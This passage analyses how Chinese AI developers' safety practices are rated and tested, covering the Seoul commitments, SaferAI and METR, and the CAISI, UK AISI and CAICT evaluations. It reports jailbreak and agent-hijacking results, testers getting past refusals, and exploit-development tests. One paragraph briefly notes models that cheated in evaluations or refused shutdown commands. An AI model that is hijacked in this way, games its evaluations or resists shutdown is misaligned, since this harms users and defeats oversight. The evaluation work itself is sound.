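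MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had signed just before the deadline, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The summit's programme included no follow-up from companies that had promised frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

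Private organisations checked compliance instead. METR keeps a public list of the frameworks that companies have published and the signatories without one. In March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named seven companies without a framework, including Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia. By December 2025 Nvidia had published one, and METR still listed the other six as having none.

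By then 20 companies had signed. Twelve had published a framework, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six had published nothing that METR counted. All three Chinese signatories had therefore broken the promise, but so had Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. MiniMax and 01.AI had only days to meet the original deadline, so their initial delay is easier to excuse than Zhipu's. In July 2026, about 17 months after the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai.

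Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed Chinese industry commitments but did not sign at Seoul, so they broke no promise to publish, and METR's list of missing frameworks doesn't mention them. Because Zhipu did sign at Seoul, it faced a criticism that its domestic rivals avoided, even though they had no framework either.

### Ratings that start from a published framework

SaferAI, a France-based nonprofit (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), scores what companies commit to in their frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's researchers apply 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who oversees the process. Each criterion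 gets a score from 0%, when the framework does not mention it, to 100%, when the framework meets the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" earns less than a firm commitment.

The researchers scored 12 frameworks, none of them from a Chinese company. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI appear only in a footnote, among the signatories that had not published what they promised. The same footnote lists Alibaba and DeepSeek as having neither signed nor published.

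SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no framework, so SaferAI could not have rated them without changing its method.

The ranking omits companies without a framework, so Cohere, which published a policy, came last, while Zhipu, which promised one but did not deliver it, has no score. Anyone who looks only at the ranking could conclude that Cohere has the weakest commitments of any major developer, when several others have no framework at all. Giving the six missing signatories scores of zero would lower the median from 18% to about 13.5%. A company that cares only about its place in such a table might do better to publish nothing than a weak policy.

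There is a reasonable case for leaving these companies out, because SaferAI rates documents, and a company without a framework may still manage risks internally. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does not keep its commitments. Their example of the second problem is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its evaluation results. A zero for Zhipu would mean that it had published no commitments, not that it did no safety work. The clearest solution would be to list such companies in the main table as "no framework published", without a number, so that readers see the gap but don't mistake it for a measurement of what the company does.

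In 2024 SaferAI considered all publicly available documents, including research papers and system cards, so it could more easily have rated companies without a framework. It later considered only frameworks, because they are formal commitments and because companies differ greatly in how much else they publish. This made the comparison between rated companies fairer, but a Chinese developer could no longer earn credit for safety information in a technical paper.

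SaferAI's criteria still apply to the Chinese companies indirectly, through the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain, and SaferAI supplied evidence, but the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. They grade every company in the index, so a company without a framework gets a low grade rather than no grade.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also compares the same 12 policies but does not score them. It quotes the policies under nine headings and records which ones contain each element. All 12 describe safeguards for releasing a model, for instance, but only eight set conditions for halting its development. Chinese developers are absent for the same reason as in SaferAI's study, so they can use the comparison to see what other companies have written, but it does not cover their own practices.

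AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, looks beyond frameworks at how leading companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. This can change the results considerably. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas their own study gave them 20% and 21%. AI Lab Watch does not cover all the companies in the AI Safety Index, so the Future of Life Institute had to add safety research from the missing ones. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, before the release of the Chinese models that the institute assessed in 2026, so it is a poor guide to how any Chinese developer works now.

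### Which Chinese developers have a rating

Most large Chinese developers have no grade or score in any of the more recent assessments. The table covers the eight large developers and 01.AI, which is relevant mainly because it signed the Seoul commitments.

| Developer | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) | SaferAI's study (December 2025) | METR's policy comparison (December 2025) | Signed the Seoul commitments |
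|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | D- | 26 | Not rated | Not included | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 32 | Not rated | Not included | No |
| Z.ai | D- | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | February 2025 |
| 01.AI | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | February 2025 |
| Moonshot | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | No |
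| ByteDance | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | No |
| Tencent | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | No |
| Baidu | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not included | No |

ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax are the large developers without a rating. The first three are striking omissions because their other products already reach so many people. The AI Safety Index selects companies mainly by how capable their models are, so it can leave out a developer with a huge audience but a lower-ranked model. SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results includes more Chinese companies but measures only disclosure. The lack of a rating is not evidence that a company is more or less careful than DeepSeek.

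Even the companies with ratings have less independent confirmation than the number of assessors suggests. The Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence and on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, so a gap in those sources could affect more than one assessment. Only Alibaba and DeepSeek have results from both the institute and the Stanford-led team. Z.ai, which narrowly scored highest of the three in the AI Safety Index, has no second rating in the table to check that result against.

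## Foreign tests of Chinese models

Testers can examine models from developers that the ratings above leave out, because they need a model rather than a policy document or a survey reply. American and British government testers have both examined models from Moonshot, which has no grade in any of those ratings. It is less certain what the results show about how a company manages risk, and critics have faulted the best-known test for both its politics and its method.

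### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built the others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

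The main safety results concern jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI defines agent hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may process, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

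*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports more detailed figures from the evaluation. The table shows which model each result belongs to.

| Measure | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek | US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Likelihood that an agent follows malicious instructions | R1-0528 | 12 times the US rate | – | NIST |
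| Hijacked agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Answers that match misleading Communist Party narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| The same, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Tasks solved on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark | V3.1 | 40% | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |

The headline security figures therefore come from a different model than the headline performance figures. V3.1 was the newest and most capable of the three, while R1-0528 was the most secure. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* mistakenly attributed the 94% and the 12-fold difference to DeepSeek's most current model. This probably doesn't make DeepSeek look much better or worse, because V3.1 was no more secure overall than R1-0528.

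The result for two-factor codes suggests that the gap was wide in absolute terms too, although a ratio such as "12 times" can make a small difference look large if the US agents almost never fail. Ticong gives jailbreak ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. That gap is about the same size as NIST's, although NIST's 94% for DeepSeek is just below Ticong's range, perhaps because Ticong's figures cover other models or types of request.

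All three models are now out of date, so anyone who quotes the 94% today is describing a model from 2025.

### What later government tests measured

CAISI and UK AISI have since tested newer Chinese models, but most of their results concern the models' capabilities rather than whether their safeguards work. Weak safeguards are more dangerous in a model that can break into computer networks, but a capability score doesn't show how careful the developer was.

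#### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also counted the model's downloads and found that it agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The report has no results on jailbreaks, hijacking or refusals of dangerous requests.

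CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) has none either. It covers cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models, although on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had matched models only about two months old.

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again covered safety, and described the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

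GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking. For each model, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks and tested that attack in scenarios involving email, calendars and documents. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This second test is weak evidence because it covered only one malicious task and five runs.

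The results on cyber misuse depend on how the tester phrased the request. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, with or without a public jailbreak. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.2 refused none of these, so the 30 requests alone would have made its safeguards look much stronger.

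GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the US ones. CAISI measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. The result is therefore evidence of weak refusals, but it does not show that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

#### Cyber tests by UK AISI

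In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the most cyber-capable models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

The testers also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model weaker than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than V4-Pro. UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's figure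 of an eight-month lag for V4 doesn't contradict this, because it averages five domains.

UK AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Price also matters to an attacker. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

This study discusses safeguards only briefly and reports that they hardly impeded the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

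#### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for developing exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

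Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network that UK AISI had used, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result applies to small, poorly defended systems.

UK AISI and CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. However, to measure full capability, they had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are the filters and other controls that a company runs around a model. The assessment therefore does not compare Moonshot's safeguards with those of its US competitors.

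| Published | Chinese models | Tester | Capability | Safeguards and agent security | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI | Yes | Yes | Cost, political content, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Yes | No | Political content, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Yes | No | Cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Yes | Yes | None |
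| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Cyber only | Brief remarks | Cost |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber only | Brief remarks | None |

Only the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation and the assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 contain systematic safety tests. Neither covers an Alibaba model, and none of the six evaluations covers a model from ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. CAISI's safety results for DeepSeek's V4 appear only as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

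### How much Chinese models differ

CAISI's 2025 results for DeepSeek are a poor guide to Chinese models in general. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models on their resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (higher is better). Alibaba's four Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.7 and 99.5, slightly above Claude-4.5 (98.5) and well above GPT-5 (90.2). DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8, almost the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o (51.4) and better than xAI's Grok 3 (47.4).

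The comparison between R1 and GPT-4o affects how to interpret CAISI's figures of 94% and 8%, because CAISI compared R1-0528 with some of the strongest American models of the time. The gap could have been much smaller with an older or less protected American model, but R1 would still have been easy to jailbreak.

Models from a single company can differ almost as much, and how careful DeepSeek appears depends on which of its models is tested. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek's V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Even without a jailbreak, the variant gave harmful answers in 11.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for V3.2. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 18% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi-K2.

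These scores come from different prompt sets and grading methods, so ranking them together makes no sense.

### From a model's behaviour to a company's practices

The 94% figure alone is not enough to establish that DeepSeek has poor safety practices, although that may be true.

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, rather than using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services. This setup is one reason for caution. CAISI acknowledges that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

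The US models in the safeguard tests had more protection. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus through their developers' cloud interfaces, with system-level safeguards on. These included filters for particular subjects where the developer used them. On biological questions, for example, part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models may be due to these filters rather than to differences in training.

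The 2025 evaluation has the same problem. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all the models locally instead of through their developers' interfaces. This can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. Only gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, could have been run the same way as DeepSeek's. A separate jailbreak rate for gpt-oss would be the most useful comparison, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the US reference models.

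Testing without the developer's filters is reasonable because many people use open-weight models that way. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on a private server gets what CAISI tested, and CAISI says it chose the configuration for that reason. If anything, its results understate the problem, because CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place and people who have the weights can remove them. CAISI describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

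According to UK AISI, developers of closed models can monitor use, ban users, improve the filters or withdraw the model, but developers of open-weight models permanently lose these options for every copy that others run. Filters on DeepSeek's website therefore do little to address a bad test result for the downloaded model. They protect the website's users, but anyone with harmful intentions can avoid the website.

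This reply also makes the tests more relevant to company practice, because publishing the weights is itself a company decision. Outsiders can see that Z.ai released a model that never refused to develop exploits in CAISI's test, and they can reasonably criticise that decision without knowing Z.ai's internal procedures. They still can't see whether Z.ai assessed the danger first.

Some safety work also takes place outside the model. Eric Hartford, an independent developer who defends open-weight models, advises people who build products with them to add a separate filter, such as Qwen3Guard. Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had made a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats. Tests of the unmodified weights don't measure either safeguard. Both safeguards work only when people choose to use them, so they help an honest business worried about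 its chatbot more than they hinder a user with bad intentions.

#### What a weak refusal rate leaves open

If a fair test shows that a model is easy to jailbreak, its developer may never have tested for jailbreaks, or may have tested with easier ones and been satisfied. It may also have found the weakness and released the model anyway, perhaps because it expected other companies to add filters or because stricter refusals would have annoyed ordinary users. The 94% result is consistent with each of these explanations, which reflect very differently on the company's safety practices.

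DeepSeek probably knew that its models were easy to jailbreak, since its own papers report high jailbreak rates. This makes its decision to release them harder to defend, but it also shows that the company did some testing. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* suggests that the rates are high because DeepSeek spent less on safety training than US companies did. This is plausible, but Hartford cites no spending figures, and he too is inferring a company's practices from its model's behaviour.

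Good results warrant the same caution. In *aiXamine*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models resisted jailbreaks better than any American model listed, but the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluation in the documents on Qwen 3.5 Max. Strong resistance to jailbreaks is rarely accidental, so somebody at Alibaba probably worked on it, but it doesn't show that the company has a policy on when to halt a release or a team that responds to incidents.

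CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment bears most directly on safety practices where it notes what the developer, Z.ai, had published on each subject, rather than in its test results. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, although it had published a cyber score for the earlier GLM-5. It may have run such tests without releasing the results. But the model did well against hijacking, and Z.ai would have had an obvious reason to publish that result if it had measured it.

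A series of tests would support firmer conclusions than a single one. If a developer learned of a weakness from a published test and then released several more models with the same weakness, it could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The government tests don't yet support such a conclusion about any Chinese company, because CAISI has published full safety tests of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models only once each. The two sets of tests used different requests and different American models for comparison.

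### The dispute over CAISI's motives and method

CAISI tests Chinese models partly because the White House told it to. The *2025 AI Action Plan* directs it to study frontier models from China and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". According to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the plan also calls for national-security evaluations by CAISI, security agencies and research institutions. It suggests these could cover biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure, malign foreign influence and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States.

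This mandate explains why the DeepSeek evaluation combined such different subjects. NIST's summary begins by listing "performance, cost, security and adoption" as areas where DeepSeek lags, but only security concerns safety in the sense used by the AI Safety Index and similar ratings. Adoption affects how many people a weakness could harm, while cost has no bearing on whether a model will help a criminal. Political content is also separate from security, since a model that repeats government propaganda can mislead its users and still reliably refuse to write malware. CAISI, for example, described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model and later as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

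Political testing can legitimately help some users. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines DeepSeek's foreign-policy biases and advises national-security organisations to keep evaluating the models they use. But such results should not count towards a judgement of how DeepSeek manages dangerous capabilities.

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, so its data could not support a claim about all foreign AI. MeriTalk noted that in the report, CAISI itself called the results preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations and said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

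Soon after the evaluation came out, Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. The bill's merits depend largely on where users' data goes, which the jailbreak and hijacking results do not show.

Hartford's essay is the most detailed technical criticism here, but it is partisan. He calls the evaluation a "political hit piece," and he has a stake in the argument because he makes AI models without built-in refusals. Some of his points are still sound. He distinguishes between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China; running the weights on one's own machine, which does not; and using a copy hosted by a third party, which sets the privacy rules. He says CAISI blurred these cases by counting downloads while warning of risks to national security. He is also right that outsiders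 can't reproduce results from private benchmarks.

Hartford's other objections are weaker. He criticizes CAISI for not comparing DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's. More comparisons would have helped, but the evaluation did include gpt-oss, which Hartford himself calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". He also objects that CAISI gave no method for a claim that DeepSeek costs more per token. NIST's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance across 13 benchmarks, and a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more by that measure if it needs more of them. He also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, but NIST does not allege any in its summary.

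CAISI has a reason to keep some tests private, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and so inflate their models' scores. The V4 evaluation suggests that the choice of benchmarks matters a great deal, since DeepSeek's made the model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders still have to trust CAISI's results on the private tests, which include those for hijacking and safeguards.

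CAISI also has a conflict of interest, although it is independent of DeepSeek. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. It therefore works with American developers while also publishing comparisons between their models and those of Chinese competitors.

The later reports are some evidence that this interest does not determine CAISI's results. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release and that no public hijacking attack had worked against it. The 2026 findings do not support the claim that American AI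 dominates. The reports on V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no results on Communist Party talking points, although the Action Plan calls for them.

UK AISI's study partly checks CAISI's findings from outside the US government. Like CAISI, it found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities are close to those of Opus 4.6, at least on short tasks, and that the safeguards of open-weight models do little to stop a determined tester. It did not repeat CAISI's jailbreak or biology tests. *aiXamine* supports the direction of the 2025 jailbreak result, since R1 scored far below GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, but it used other attacks and a different scale. Because the weights of R1-0528 are public, a university in any country could run a similar test on the same model, but it would need the private requests to repeat CAISI's test exactly.

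## What assessors inside China examine and publish

Several Chinese institutions test DeepSeek's models, so people in China don't need foreign testers to learn how the models behave. Fangcun AI's October 2026 report is one example of this testing. A state-linked institute has rated 15 coding models from three Chinese companies, a Shanghai laboratory publishes reports on extreme risks, and a Beijing consultancy tracks the models of 15 developers. The filing procedure also covers company records that no foreign assessor sees. All of this counts against the claim that outside scrutiny of Chinese developers comes mainly from abroad.

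### The filing, step by step

The filing goes back to the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, whose Article 17 requires a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the assessment got a clear standard in early 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) made that document a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

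The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes any popular chatbot. It defines a provider as someone who offers such a service through an interface. Publishing a model's weights for download does not seem to meet that definition, so the weights that CAISI and UK AISI test may reach the public without going through this procedure. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run public chatbots, which do need approval.

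The company that provides a generative AI service tests it first. The 2024 text, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, applies to service providers that carry out safety assessments. Regulators and third-party evaluation institutions can use the 2025 standard as a reference, so they may also test the company's service.

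The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company must sample the content, and it may not use the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" information. It samples again after collection. The assessor then manually checks a sample of at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must be acceptable.

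The next check covers the model's answers. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31. This threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so in this respect the Chinese test is closer to CAISI's tests of downloaded weights than to a test of DeepSeek's website.

A model can meet the overall 90% threshold despite a serious weakness in one area. The bank must hold at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. A risk with 20 questions makes up 1% of the bank, so if the sample has the same proportions as the bank, a model could fail every question on that risk and still pass.

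Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't meet the standard with a model that refuses every sensitive question.

Part of the assessment covers the company's practices. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to check the model regularly for backdoors, prepare emergency measures, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and reassess a model after important updates. The assessor reads internal rules, samples at least a tenth of certain records and interviews the person responsible for intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues want auditors elsewhere to have this kind of access.

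A service must tell users what it is suitable for, what its limitations are, roughly which models and algorithms it uses, and what personal information it collects. It does not have to disclose its test results, so the public cannot tell whether a chatbot passed with 91% or 99%, or which risks it handled worst.

The procedure is also less independent than a regulator's approval might suggest. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI helped to draft the 2025 standard. Companies often help to write technical standards because they know the technology, but these companies helped to choose the questions and pass marks for their own products. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear how far companies rushing to release new models would follow such standards, and thought that the standards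 body had recently become less transparent.

### How far the rules reach severe risks

Of the 31 risks, eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of other people. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medicine and finance. None mentions help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. A tester could put a question about bomb-making under promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but the test would measure only whether the answer was acceptable, not how much the model could help a competent attacker.

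CSET reads the standards as a response to the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zhang Linghan directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI doesn't require regular red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave). She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government. The latest revision of the Cybersecurity Law didn't change this, since it created no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

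Severe risks appear instead in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has published in a new edition every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that version 2.0, from 2025, is not binding, but thought it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. The drafters worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, and raised the risks of people misusing open-source models and of humans losing control over AI.

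Version 2.0 also added a way of grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. The first version contained only the idea of grading AI systems. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, described the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle.

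None of this requires a company to run or publish a particular test. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that this is deliberate. According to the piece, the regulator has avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260 and the yearly updates.

TC260 released the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, reports that the new version discusses models that cheated in evaluations or refused commands to shut down, and treats AI agents and robots as separate subjects. The framework recommends that every agent have its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs and a human who approves risky operations. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk,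 which few Western assessors would do.

The frameworks could still change what the filing tests. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China reported that at the group's first meeting Zhou called for work on frontier risks (the extreme risks of the most advanced models) and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. If the group writes a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, companies may have to produce the evidence that the Future of Life Institute could not find, but outsiders would benefit only if the companies also had to publish it.

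### Promises by the industry

China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), issued safety commitments in December 2024. The AI Safety Index's reviewers considered these commitments in place of the missing safety frameworks.

Companies renewed the promises in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments, on AI agents.

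AI Frontiers treated compliance as an open question and a key sign of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. A published check of each signatory against each promise would amount to a domestic practice rating. The check could be simple, since METR's list of Seoul signatories made Zhipu's failure visible while recording little more than yes or no.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT is China's closest equivalent to CAISI. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has run several rounds of tests since. Companies register to take part, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. A good result helps persuade customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to join.

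The most informative round of tests covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and a fuller account that November. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests covered ordinary failures, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as requests for malware.

Some of the results were poor. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts by describing what they wanted, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAISI's later exploit-development tests of GLM-5.2 are consistent with these results, though CAISI tested a newer model with different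 requests.

CAICT, a Chinese state institute, publicly reported weak safeguards in models from the same three companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. However, it anonymised most of the results, so readers know which companies took part and how many models fell into each category, but generally not how a particular model performed. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, called the tests "very intriguing" but pointed to this limit.

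The anonymity is only partial. Eleven of the 15 models had medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been in those categories. DeepSeek's results can't be inferred this way, because both of its models could have been among the four with lower risk.

CAICT has also named a model, DeepSeek's R1. In a joint test with Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, it found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content risk. In the same report, CAICT wrote that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced three times as much harmful output under attack as before, a 200% increase. The second finding matters more for safety, but readers can't connect it to a company.

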